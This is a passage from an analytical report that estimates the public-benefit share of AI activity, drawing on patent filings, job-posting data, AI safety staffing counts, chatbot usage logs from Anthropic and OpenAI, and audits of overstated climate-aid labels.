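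WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) adds 18,862 patent families from 2024 and 37,808 from 2025, more than in the previous ten years combined. But it sorts them only by model type, data type, owner and country, so it can't be used to update the 10% figure for life sciences.

The closest available category to life sciences is patents for generative AI that works with data on molecules, genes or proteins. These rose from 523 families in 2023 to 766 in 2025, while their share of all generative AI families fell from about 4% to 2%. That drop is weak evidence that the life-science share fell, because only 685 of the 5,346 life-science families in the 2024 report used such data, and more of them used images or video.

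### Company and university portfolios

WIPO's 2024 report also breaks down the patents of the ten companies and ten research organisations with the most generative AI families. Adding up each group's families gives these shares:

| Application area | Ten companies (8,127 families) | Ten research organisations (1,819 families) |
|---|---|---|
| Software and other | 63% | 62% |
| Life sciences | 5.8% | 12.0% |
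| Transportation | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Business solutions | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Education | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Energy management and agriculture | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The research organisations, most of them universities, devoted about twice as large a share of their patents to life sciences as the companies did. About a third of the University of California's patents were in life sciences, according to WIPO's *GenAI at the Beginning* (2025). The research organisations did not devote a larger share of their patents to education than the companies did.

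The companies' life-science share depends heavily on Ping An, a Chinese insurance group that holds 227 of their 472 life-science families. Without Ping An, the share would be 3.7%. Eight of the ten research organisations are Chinese, so the table is a poor guide to what American or European universities patent.

Under the payer measure, most university patents would probably count as public, but companies build on them too. Fang and colleagues found that private firms in China were slightly more likely to cite AI patents from universities and state-owned enterprises than those from other private firms.

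### AI patents for the climate

Climate is the easiest public-benefit field to find in patents, because patent offices already tag relevant inventions with the code Y02. The code covers technologies that limit climate change or help people adapt to it, so researchers can search for AI patents with this code.

Verendel (2023), in *Tracking artificial intelligence in climate inventions with patent data*, found 4,390 patents that were both AI and climate-related among more than six million US patents granted from 1976 to 2019. These made up 2.7% of AI patents, which he identified with an earlier WIPO method based on keywords and subject codes. Emer, Mina and Vandin (2025), in *The anatomy of Green AI technologies*, used the US patent office's dataset instead and found 63,326 such patents. Much of the difference probably comes from the dataset's broader definition of AI, though their count also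 includes four more years and a code for smart electricity grids.

The climate label is broad as well. The largest group in Emer and colleagues' data, with 27,435 patents, is about data processing and computer memory. Y02 covers ways to reduce the energy use of computing equipment, so a more efficient chip can count as climate technology even if it runs an advertising system. Another 2,179 patents are about controlling combustion engines. Herman (2026) likewise found that fossil-fuel efficiency and industrial decarbonisation together formed one of the three main fields in patents that apply AI to the energy transition. An engine that burns less fuel may reduce emissions, but the patent can't show whether people drive more as a result.

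Patents can also show where inventions benefit others more than their owners. Emer and colleagues estimated a patent's value to its owner from how the company's share price moved when it received the patent, which was possible for about 42% of their sample. Later inventors often cited weather-forecasting patents, but these had only modest value to their owners, as one would expect if companies can't charge for most of the benefit of a good forecast. Irrigation patents, however, were among the most valuable to their owners, so some inventions that help people adapt to climate change do have a market.

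Researchers have also studied narrower areas. In *Artificial intelligence for climate change*, for example, Podrecca, Culot and colleagues (2024) studied 5,919 manufacturing patents. Verendel notes that most research on AI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a whole has relied on expert reviews instead of large datasets. Automated sorting would be faster, but classifiers for the goals often give conflicting results.

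### How often patents cite responsible-AI research

Patents rarely cite research on making AI fair, private or accountable. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) searched for US patents that cited any of 1,747 such papers from 2015 to 2022. They found the papers by comparing abstracts with 25 terms, taking some from a US government framework for managing AI risks and adding others on sustainability, governance and accountability. They also checked whether each paper had code on GitHub, a software-sharing website.

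| Topic | Papers | Cited in a patent | Linked to shared code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (53%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (42%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52%) |
| **Total** | **1,747** | **97 (5.6%)** | **860 (49%)** |

The 5.6% will probably rise. Septiandri and colleagues estimate that a paper takes more than eight years on average to get its first patent citation, and even the oldest papers they studied were only about eight years old. The figure for shared code is probably too high for responsible-AI research in general, because the researchers deliberately added papers with public code to their collection.

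It is also unclear whether patents cite responsible-AI papers less often than other AI papers. The researchers say that papers on computer vision and language processing reach patents or code more often than responsible-AI papers do, and give rates of 17% and 19%. But their table shows that almost half of the responsible-AI papers reached code alone, which is higher than both rates, so the published comparison doesn't make sense.

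A citation doesn't show that the invention is responsible, either. A patent for a surveillance system, like those Kalluri and colleagues studied, could cite a paper on privacy.

### What patents leave out

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. That right is much more valuable to a company that wants to sell the invention than to a charity that wants every farmer to have its crop app. Verendel points out that academics and public-interest developers often release AI inventions openly without patenting them. Some owners patent an invention and then let anyone use it, so a patent isn't proof of a commercial aim.

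Patents miss a lot of commercial work too. OpenAI had only 35 patent filings by late 2025, while Google's parent Alphabet had 1,083 generative AI patent families. WIPO suggests that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. Nobody knows how many AI inventions go unpatented, so patents could overstate or understate the overall public-benefit share. They may overstate health's share, because drug and biomedical companies rely on patents more than software companies do.

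Incentives to file also differ by country. Inventors in China accounted for about three-quarters of the generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025. Critics argue that subsidies and official targets have encouraged low-quality patents there. Fang and colleagues found that investors valued Chinese companies' AI patents more highly than their other patents, which suggests that many are worth something. But the study covers only publicly listed companies, so it doesn't show whether universities' AI patents are valuable.

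Filing a patent in several countries costs more than filing in one, and can be a sign that the owner expects the invention to sell. Only 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 had filings in two or more jurisdictions, partly because Chinese applicants mostly file at home. Owners of recent inventions may also still file elsewhere.

One company's filings can change a country's total. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank filed patent applications for almost 3,000 generative AI inventions in 2023, and nearly all of them became public in 2025. That was the main reason Japan's yearly count rose from 398 patent families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025.

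As SoftBank's filings show, patent data are also out of date when they appear. Most offices publish an application about 18 months after filing, and the US typically takes 24 to 30 months to grant a patent. If developers began moving towards health or education in early 2026, most of the resulting applications would not be public until mid-2027 or later, though China often publishes sooner.

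## What do job postings show?

American employers asked for AI skills in 2.56% of the jobs they advertised online in 2025. Health and education employers placed perhaps 11% of those AI postings, though that estimate combines figures from sources that aren't fully comparable. It uses the field measure, since it sorts postings by the employer's industry.

### How Lightcast finds AI jobs

Most of the figures come from Lightcast, a company that analyses job markets. Its software copies advertisements from job boards and company websites. Employers often advertise one job on several sites, and up to 80% of the advertisements Lightcast collects are duplicates, according to its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*. Lightcast therefore compares job titles, companies and locations, and counts matches within 60 days as a single posting. After 60 days the count starts again, so an employer that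 advertised the same job every day for a year on different sites would add six postings to the total.

Lightcast then searches each posting for skills from a list of more than 33,000. Over 300 of these are AI skills, and a posting that mentions just one counts as an AI job, according to Stanford HAI's appendix. The AI skills include machine learning and computer vision, but also interactive kiosks, programmatic media buying (automated purchasing of advertisements) and screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people. A posting for a web designer who can make pages work with a screen reader could therefore count as an AI job, just like one for an engineer who trains large models.

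Each posting counts under its employer's industry, and each company has only one industry, so a retailer's postings for AI engineers count as retail. If a defence contractor hires an engineer to build a system for the army, the job counts under the contractor's industry, not public administration.

Counts for a past year can also change, because Lightcast reclassifies its entire history of postings every four weeks. That may be why two analyses of its data disagree. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, reports 1.12 million American AI postings in 2025, or 2.8% of all postings, in its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). Stanford HAI reports that California had 170,881 AI postings, or 17.18% of the national total, which implies about 995,000 nationwide.

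### Was anyone hired, and to do what?

Lightcast warns that postings, vacancies and hires are different things. PwC's figures imply about 40 million postings in 2025. American employers were hiring about 5.2 million people a month, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), which comes to about 62 million over the year. So some postings must have led to several hires, or many people must have found work without an online advertisement.

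Governments also seem to fill jobs more slowly than information companies do. In January 2026, governments had 748,000 openings and made 318,000 hires, while information companies had 113,000 openings and made 90,000 hires. Dividing hires by openings doesn't give the share of openings that were filled, because openings are counted on the last day of the month and hires over the whole month. If governments are also slower to fill AI jobs, postings overstate how many AI workers they gain.

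It is even harder to tell what a new employee will work on. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, used software to group the wording around AI terms in several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025. In 52% of them, the wording best matched building or directly using AI. About a quarter gave no clear context, using phrases such as "we are an AI-first company". Another 14% mentioned AI because the employer used it for recruiting.

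The context in which a posting mentions AI matters most for health jobs. About 70% of the nursing and medical technician postings that mentioned AI were classified as referring to its use in recruiting, so these workers might encounter AI only when applying for the job. The true share is probably lower, because the classification also counted some mentions of patient care as recruiting. Even so, a simple keyword count would exaggerate the amount of AI work in hospitals.

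Indeed's broader search produces a higher total than Lightcast's. About one in 25 American listings mentioned AI, according to Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026). Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that 1% of companies account for 90% of AI-related postings.

Most AI job postings are for people who will use AI rather than build it. PwC separates "user" jobs, which require AI literacy or applied skills, from "developer" jobs, which require advanced skills. Manufacturing had the highest share of developer jobs of any American sector in 2025, at only 14.3%.

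### Turning sector rates into shares of AI jobs

Stanford HAI publishes the AI share of job postings for 15 American sectors. In 2025 it was 13.2% in information, 6.5% in professional, scientific and technical services, 5.3% in finance and insurance, 2.4% in education and 1.7% in public administration.

People often misread such figures as saying that 13.2% of AI jobs are in information and 1.7% are in government. The 13.2% actually means that out of every 1,000 jobs that information companies advertised, 132 required an AI skill. The 15 rates add up to only 51%, and the other 49% isn't hiding in the sectors that the chart omits. To find where the AI jobs are, one has to multiply each rate by the number of postings in the sector:

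AI postings in a sector = all postings in the sector × the sector's AI rate

The chart leaves out health care, which is a serious gap because health employers place about a fifth of all American postings. The closest substitute is PwC's worldwide AI rate for health and social work, which is 0.90%, the lowest of the eight sectors PwC covers. PwC also gives the share of American postings in technology, media and telecoms (3.1%), health (20.3%) and government (2.3%). It has no separate category for education, so the education row below uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for that sector's share of job openings in January 2026.

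| Sector | All postings | AI rate | AI postings | Share of 1.12 million AI postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.24 million | 13.2% | 164,000 | 14.6% |
| Health | 8.12 million | 0.9% | 73,000 | 6.5% |
| Education | 2.17 million | 2.4% | 53,000 | 4.7% |
| Government | 0.92 million | 1.7% | 16,000 | 1.4% |

The misreading happens to give nearly the right answer for information and government, but it is badly wrong for health. Although health has the lowest AI rate in the table, it has so many jobs that it probably advertises more than four times as many AI positions as government.

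These estimates are rough because the table applies Stanford HAI's rate for the information sector to PwC's slightly different technology sector, and a worldwide rate to American health care. Health's share of AI postings would be 3.6% if the true American health rate were 0.5%, and 10.9% if it were 1.5%. Health and education together could account for 8% to 16%. The central estimate of 11% matches the public-interest share of private investment, but the range is too wide for the match to mean much.

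Government's share is even less certain. PwC's figure of 2.3% of postings looks low beside the official survey, in which governments had 7.2% of openings even without state and local education. Part of the difference arises because the survey is a snapshot, which gives more weight to jobs that stay open for a long time. The survey figure also includes public hospitals. Using 7.2% would triple government's share of AI postings to 4.3%. Lightcast's data could have a gap in one sector even if, as the company says, they capture over 99% of American labour demand overall.

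Adding government to health and education raises the total from 11% to between 13% and 16%, though a stricter standard could make it much lower.

### Ethics and governance skills

Postings also allow a count by skill instead of by industry. Lightcast has a group of skills called "AI ethics, governance, and regulations", which appeared in 0.05% of all American postings in 2025. Dividing by the AI rate gives the share of AI postings:

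0.05% ÷ 2.56% = 2%, or about one AI posting in fifty

Stanford HAI rounds the first figure to two decimal places, so the true share could be between 1.8% and 2.1%. This share corresponds to roughly 20,000 postings.

The group contains eight skills: ethical AI, AI security, AI safety, AI alignment, AI risk, human-AI interaction, AI literacy and data sovereignty. Some of these are only loosely related to ethics. A posting from an advertising agency that asks for "AI literacy" would count, and so would one from a cloud company that needs someone who knows the laws on where it may store data. The group also misses relevant work. Lightcast puts explainable AI in a different group, and a posting for an engineer to check a lending model for bias would not count if it mentioned only machine learning.

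The 2% does not measure the public-benefit share of AI jobs. It would leave out a hospital job building a system to detect sepsis, and could include a bank job keeping a chatbot within the law.

### How many people work on AI safety?

Organisations focused on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. Roughly 620 did technical research and 490 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 was 400, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search for organisations.

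The total covers 113 active organisations, and many of the staff numbers are guesses. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. The total also includes people at broad research centres who mostly study other questions.

The omissions are probably larger. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 people, but a researcher there puts its technical staff at about 18. Many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and Chinese groups seem to be underrepresented. Two machine learning conferences accepted roughly 1,000 safety papers in 2026, an unusually high number for 620 people to have written. The 1,100 figure is better treated as the number of people at known safety organisations than as the size of the field.

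Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta account for about 110 of the 1,100. That count seems low, especially since Anthropic's entry covers only interpretability. Three public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, account for about 135. Most of the rest work at charities, universities and start-ups, so safety work looks much less commercial than AI as a whole under the payer measure.

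The 20,000 American postings that mention ethics or governance skills far outnumber the 1,100 safety specialists in the headcount. Even if the true worldwide number of specialists were several times higher, most of those postings would have to be for something else, such as legal compliance, computer security or general familiarity with AI.

### AI hiring by governments and nonprofits

Governments are advertising more AI jobs, mostly for people who will use the technology. Worldwide, AI jobs rose from 1.6% of government postings in 2024 to 2.7% in 2025, according to PwC. AI postings grew by 55.7%, while government postings overall fell by 7.5%. But AI postings had dropped by 16.8% the year before, so the increase over two years was about 30%.

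In the United States, the rate in public administration rose from 1.2% to 1.7%. Australian governments also trail other employers. *AI mentions rise in Australian job ads, Indeed says* (Williams, 2026) reports that 2.7% of public-sector postings on Indeed mentioned AI, compared with 6.2% of all postings.

Only 6% of government AI postings worldwide are for developers. PwC suggests that governments tend to buy AI systems instead of building their own. If so, private contractors advertise many of the jobs behind public-sector AI, and the government rate understates how much AI work the public pays for.

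Health employers increased their AI postings by 49.5% worldwide in 2025, from a low base. In the United States, health care has been slower to adopt AI than even construction, according to Lightcast's *Healthcare Is Not Immune to AI Disruptions*.

These data reveal little about nonprofits. Stanford HAI's chart omits "other services", the industry that includes many charities, foundations and advocacy groups, along with hairdressers and car repair shops. Other nonprofits run hospitals and universities, so their jobs fall under health and education. PwC's eight sectors don't include a nonprofit category either. A useful count would require matching employers' names to a register of charities.

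### Does public-benefit work pay less?

Jobs that require AI skills advertise higher pay than other jobs, but the difference is smallest in government. PwC's American figures for 2025 give these premiums:

| Sector | Extra pay for AI jobs over other jobs in the same sector |
|---|---|
| Government and public sector | 24% |
| Health | 39% |
| Financial services | 54% |
| Technology, media and telecoms | 65% |
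| Consumer markets | 150% |

The pattern is similar in Britain, where the premium is 12% in government and 34.2% on average, according to PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026).

PwC cautions against using the wage premiums for AI jobs to compare salaries between sectors, since each premium depends on what other jobs in the same sector pay. Suppose an ordinary government job pays $70,000 and an ordinary shop job pays $35,000. With a premium of 24% in government and 150% in retail, the AI jobs would pay $86,800 and $87,500, which is almost the same.

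PwC also doesn't describe any adjustment for occupation. The retail premium may largely reflect the pay gap between data scientists and cashiers, which would exist even if neither used AI. The same problem affects Lightcast's finding that American health care postings with two or more AI skills offer nearly $30,000 a year more.

Worldwide, the government premium is 20% for AI users and 47% for developers, compared with averages of 67% and 103% across all sectors. PwC puts the overall government premium at 16%, lower than the figure for either group, probably because the separate figures for users and developers cover only countries with data going back to 2012.

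Low premiums would make it harder for governments to attract specialists, and would fit with most new American AI PhDs choosing companies. But measuring the pay gap itself would require comparing what an agency, a charity and a company in the same city pay for the same job, such as a machine learning engineer with five years' experience.

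## What is AI used for once it is deployed?

People use Claude more for work than for anything else, while most consumer use of ChatGPT is unrelated to work. Both findings come from the chatbot makers' own logs, which are the most direct evidence of what people do with AI. But the logs don't separate commercial from public-benefit use, since a nurse at a free clinic and an advertising executive would both count as using AI for work.

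### How companies classify conversations without reading them

AI companies use AI models to sort conversations so that employees don't have to read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries. A model then names each group, and the system arranges the groups under broader headings. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

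To test the system, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The system put 94% of them in the right category. Real conversations are probably harder to sort because people change the subject.

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT also used a model to classify messages by whether they were likely to be part of someone's job, using the earlier messages in the conversation as context. Thoughtful Technologist's blog post *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that the researchers checked their classifiers on only 149 conversations, and that human readers often disagreed about the right label. When the blogger tested the work question on an invented work conversation that ended with a casual remark, the model classified it as non-work. Such errors affect the estimated share of work messages more than the trend in that share, unless people's chatting habits also changed.

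### Why a task label doesn't show purpose

Anthropic matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The most common task is correcting software errors, which could mean fixing a hospital's booking system or an online casino. Both get the same label, so task counts are closest to the field measure.

People who use AI for tasks associated with an occupation may not work in it. Anthropic (2026) notes in *Economic primitives* that healthcare tasks on its consumer site include requests from people seeking advice on personal matters. A rise in "healthcare practitioner" tasks could therefore come from patients rather than hospitals.

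Anthropic also has Claude judge whether each conversation is for work, coursework or personal use. Claude classed 64% of software development requests as work. Anthropic compared its classifiers with a human researcher's judgement on a small set of conversations and describes the results as directionally accurate but not exact.

### What people do with Claude

Computer and mathematical tasks made up close to 40% of Claude use throughout 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Anthropic's own figures show more of a decline, from a peak of 40% in March to 34% in November. Education tasks rose from 9% in January to 15% in November (14% according to Stanford HAI). These tasks include helping pupils with homework and helping teachers prepare classes.

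Three months later, computer and mathematical tasks stood at 35%, as Anthropic (2026) reports in *Learning curves*. The purposes had changed more:

| Purpose of Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | 46% |
| Personal | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |

Coursework's share of Claude use fell over the winter, but students in some countries were on holiday during the week Anthropic sampled in February, and new sign-ups were bringing in more casual users. Even if coursework counts as public benefit, the fall may not mean that Claude became less useful to the public.

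Anthropic now samples conversations every day. In its June 2026 release, personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also began recording what people get from a conversation. Explanations were the most common result (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and personal or practical guidance (11%).

Code and other technical work made up only about a sixth of what the conversations produced, roughly half the share of conversations that Anthropic had matched to computing tasks in February. Part of the difference is probably because a conversation about a program can produce an explanation instead of code. What a conversation produced is no better a guide to its purpose than its task is. Of the conversations that produced a plan or strategy, 44% were for work and 49% were personal.

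### What people do with ChatGPT

ChatGPT has a much larger and more general audience. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied its consumer version from its launch to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. They classified 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI. (OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the sample as 1.5 million conversations.)

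The share of ChatGPT messages that were about work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, Gizmodo reported. The number of work messages more than tripled over roughly that period, but personal messages increased about eightfold.

The most common requests were for practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and information (21.3%). Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming, far below the share of computing tasks on Claude. The two companies use different categories, and one counts messages while the other counts conversations, but those differences can't explain such a large gap. Claude seems to attract many more programmers, so neither company's logs are a good guide to AI use in general.

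OpenAI now updates the figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The work share of consumer messages fell steadily until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and non-work messages stayed in line with past trends in the following quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, 7.8% of messages involved images or other media, the fastest-growing use (OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026)).

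Personal use can also be commercial. Axios argues that the shift towards personal use could help OpenAI sell advertising, which the company was testing in early 2026. For example, a free answer about a rash may add to both consumer surplus and advertising revenue.

### What the logs leave out

Business use is the largest omission from these studies. Companies can connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API) and send it requests without anyone opening a chatbot. The studies cover different parts of this activity, and some cover none of it.

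| Study | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clio, 2024 | One million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans | All business customers, including API users |
| Anthropic's 2026 releases | Consumer conversations, plus API requests sent directly to Anthropic | API requests that go through other companies' clouds |
| ChatGPT study, 2025 | Messages from logged-in adults on consumer plans | Business and education accounts, API use, under-18s |
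| OpenAI's updates | Messages from adults on individual plans | Enterprise and education products, API use, the coding agent Codex, people who opted out of having their data used for training |

In Anthropic's November 2025 data, 74% of API requests were for work, compared with 46% of Claude.ai conversations. Education tasks made up 4% of API use and 16% of Claude.ai use. (The 16% comes from a separate comparison in the same release, so it differs from the 15% above.) By February, automated sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API requests.

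A full count would therefore probably make AI use look more commercial under the purpose measure. But API data can also hide public-benefit work, because Anthropic sees each request without any link to earlier ones. A reading app for deaf children could appear as thousands of unconnected requests to simplify a sentence.

OpenAI has more than a million business customers, according to OpenAI (2025), and studies them separately. TechInformed reports that more than half of the active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, used it for documentation or technical writing at least once in a week. Nearly half used it for technical digital work. The documentation category doesn't separate commercial from public-benefit use, since it would include both a charity's grant report and a bank's product manual.

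### Adoption by business function

Surveys of employers cover organisations whichever AI provider they use. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, summarised by Stanford HAI, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% a year earlier. The highest rates were for these combinations of industry and function:

| Industry | Function | Respondents reporting AI use |
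|---|---|---|
| Business, legal and professional services | Knowledge management | 58% |
| Technology | Software engineering | 58% |
| Technology | Information technology | 56% |
| Consumer goods and retail | Marketing and sales | 51% |

The 88% figure is a poor measure of how much AI these organisations use, because an organisation counts if one department uses AI regularly. Scaled-up use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, was below 10% in nearly every function. TechInformed cites a nationally representative American survey in which nearly 60% of the firms that used AI used it in only one to three functions.

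Business functions are also a poor guide to public benefit. A hospital that uses AI to write job advertisements and one that uses it to plan operations could both report adoption. Researchers would need to ask what the system does for patients and who pays for it.

### Government agencies, schools, hospitals and nonprofits

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, a practice begun by a 2020 executive order. The entries describe what each system is for, so they show purpose better than contract records, which mainly show what an agency bought. But an inventory counts a tool for sorting one office's email the same as a system that millions of people rely on for benefits. The inventories also largely omit defence and intelligence uses, although defence dominates federal AI contracts.

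Company logs provide little information about AI use in schools, hospitals and nonprofits. OpenAI's consumer data exclude its education products, so they cover teachers who use their own accounts but not those who use education accounts bought by their schools. The published work categories also don't show who the employer is. Health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing work tasks on ChatGPT's consumer plans in early 2026, but the people writing it could work for a public clinic, a private hospital or an insurance company.

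### Rich and poor countries

People in rich countries use AI much more than people in poor ones. Anthropic estimates that a country with 1% higher income per person has about 0.7% higher Claude use per person. If that relationship held at all income levels, people in a country with ten times the income per person of another would use Claude about five times as much.

Claude use has also become slightly more concentrated. After adjusting for population, the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of use in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier. ChatGPT seems to be spreading more evenly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that since July 2023 the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

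The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries can widen even when use grows proportionally faster in the poor ones. Suppose a poor country goes from 1 user per 100 people to 4, while a rich one goes from 20 to 40. Use quadruples in the poor country and only doubles in the rich one, but the gap grows from 19 users per 100 people to 36.

AI use depends on more than a country's income. In Microsoft's estimates for late 2025, which Stanford HAI reproduces, 64% of people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 28.3% in the United States. These figures depend heavily on the method. In an American survey of people aged 18 to 64, about 53% used generative AI.

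Coursework also makes up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries, and personal use a smaller share. Use there might therefore look more like public benefit under the purpose measure, even though far fewer people there benefit at all. Anthropic suggests that the early users in these countries are mostly students and technical workers, so the pattern may fade as more people start using Claude.

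### How labs divide their computing spending

AI companies spend about as much on computing power for R&D, which includes training new models, as for inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. This comparison comes from Epoch AI estimates that Stanford HAI reproduces.

| Company, 2025 | R&D | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $8.3 billion | $8.0 billion | 51% |
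| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

Inference and research each support both commercial and public-benefit uses. Inference produces free homework help as well as automated sales emails. Research produces the general-purpose models behind both, so its cost is shared between them, and it may also include safety studies.

Usage logs can't supply the spending breakdown missing from the accounts. Applying February's 12% coursework share to Anthropic's inference bill would give about $320 million for coursework. But the 12% describes Claude.ai, and API use has a different mix of purposes. The calculation also assumes that every conversation costs the same. Among work conversations in Anthropic's June data, building an app typically used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as giving an explanation. Coursework conversations often produce explanations,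 so their share of the bill could be well below their share of conversations.

Even a breakdown by token wouldn't show how much good the spending does. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* similarly points out that a short answer can be worth much more to a business than a long one.

### A teacher plans a lesson

If a teacher at a state school pays for a chatbot subscription and uses it to plan a lesson on fractions, Anthropic's system would probably label the conversation as an education task done for work. That label would be accurate, but it wouldn't determine whether the use is commercial or public-benefit.

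Under the payer measure, a school employee's use of a chatbot counts as public benefit if the school reimburses her, because the government is then paying. If she pays from her own salary, it is unclear how to classify the use, because she isn't a firm, a government or a charity. An analyst who instead considered who funded the chatbot's development would call the use commercial.

The lesson falls under education in the field measure, so it counts as public benefit. It would also count if she worked for an expensive private tutoring company.

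Whether a use of AI is classed as commercial or public-benefit depends on whose aim is counted. A teacher may use AI to help her pupils understand fractions. They pay her nothing, so her use fits the definition of public benefit, though she may also want to finish work by six. The company that provides the AI wants her subscription, even if its charter also commits it to benefiting humanity.

When a teacher uses AI to write a lesson plan, her pupils benefit if the plan is better than the one she would have written, or if she spends the time she saved helping those who are stuck, but they are worse off if it contains a mistake that she doesn't notice. The log ends when she closes the chat, so to measure the outcome, a researcher would have to compare her pupils' results with those of similar classes whose teachers planned without AI.

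## Are public-benefit shares overstated?

Public-benefit shares based on a project's subject or stated aims are probably too high, at least if public benefit means helping people who don't pay. Nobody seems to have audited the AI figures, so the size of the error is uncertain. But auditors and researchers have checked similar labels on climate spending, and their estimates of the overstatement range from about a third to about three-quarters.

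### Labels on climate aid

Rich countries have promised money to help poorer ones adapt to climate change. Their aid agencies tell the OECD which projects serve that purpose. A project scores 2 if adaptation is its principal objective, 1 if it is a significant objective among others, and 0 if it is neither. The scores measure purpose, and the governments that assign them want to show they are keeping their promise.

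In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) read the descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had labelled as adaptation for 2012. They confirmed an adaptation aim in 1,317, about a quarter. Another 439 descriptions had too little detail to judge, and the remaining 3,444 had no explicit adaptation aim. Donors claimed $10.1 billion of adaptation aid, but the researchers could confirm only $2.35 billion. The apparently mislabelled projects included the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue.

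More than a third of the projects with adaptation as their principal objective looked doubtful, compared with over 70% of those where it was a secondary ("significant") objective. This is a reason to trust a count of AI papers by their main question more than a count of every paper that mentions a social need.

Some errors look like honest confusion, since many mislabelled projects had other environmental purposes. But Weikmans and colleagues cite an earlier study that found mislabelling varied with political pressure on governments over climate change, for example from green parties in parliament.

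The true overstatement may be smaller, because agency staff could have known things that the short public descriptions left out. *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting* (Borst, Wencker and Niekler, 2022) looks at 117 projects that experts working with the charity CARE had reviewed using detailed project documents. The experts thought the score was too high for 22% of them. The paper's own classifier, trained on the earlier team's judgements, put the figure at 54%.

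The classifier rated 75% of the scores as too high when run on 46,280 projects from five large donors. Adjusting the result to match the CARE experts' standard lowered that share to 32%. The adjustment relies on those 117 projects, so the 95% interval is wide, from 20% to 48%.

CARE's *Climate Adaptation Finance Fact or Fiction* (2021) calls the official figures "severely overstated", and The Daily Star's *Rich nations ‘exaggerate’ climate finance* gives CARE's estimate of the amount of money involved for 2018.

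| Check | What donors reported | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Weikmans and colleagues | $10.1 billion in 2012 | 77% of the money |
| CARE | $16.8 billion in 2018 | 42% of the money |
| Borst and colleagues, stricter standard | 46,280 projects, 2010 to 2019 | 75% of projects |
| Borst and colleagues, CARE experts' standard | The same projects | 32% of projects |

The last two rows include projects that deserved a score of 1 instead of 2, so not all of them were unrelated to adaptation.

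### Counting a whole field

The European Union aimed to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the European Commission later reported that it had spent 20.1%, or €216 billion. The Commission calculated this by sorting spending into categories and counting 0%, 40% or 100% of each as climate spending. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimates that the total was at least €72 billion too high, which would reduce the share to about 13%.

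More than 80% of the excess came from farm funding. For example, the Commission counted €16.1 billion of payments to farms in areas with natural constraints, such as poor land, although these payments don't directly address climate change. It also counted part of the money for village renewal. Of the 17 village projects the auditors looked at, ten were for local roads and only two had a link to climate action.

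The 11% share counts all private investment in health, energy and education AI as public benefit. In the study of language-technology papers, however, a classifier accepted only about half of the papers in health and medical journals as social good. If only half of the private investment helped people who don't pay, the share would fall to about 5%. The true fraction could be higher or lower, since research papers are a poor guide to what companies sell.

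Broad lists have the same problem. In the survey by Shi and colleagues, transport had more papers than any area except healthcare. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that research on AI and transport isn't always intended for non-profit applications.

### Counting potential

One widely repeated figure is that AI could help achieve 76% of the targets in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It comes from *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2019). A group of experts looked for published evidence on each of the 169 targets and agreed that AI might support 128 of them. They also found that it might hinder 58.

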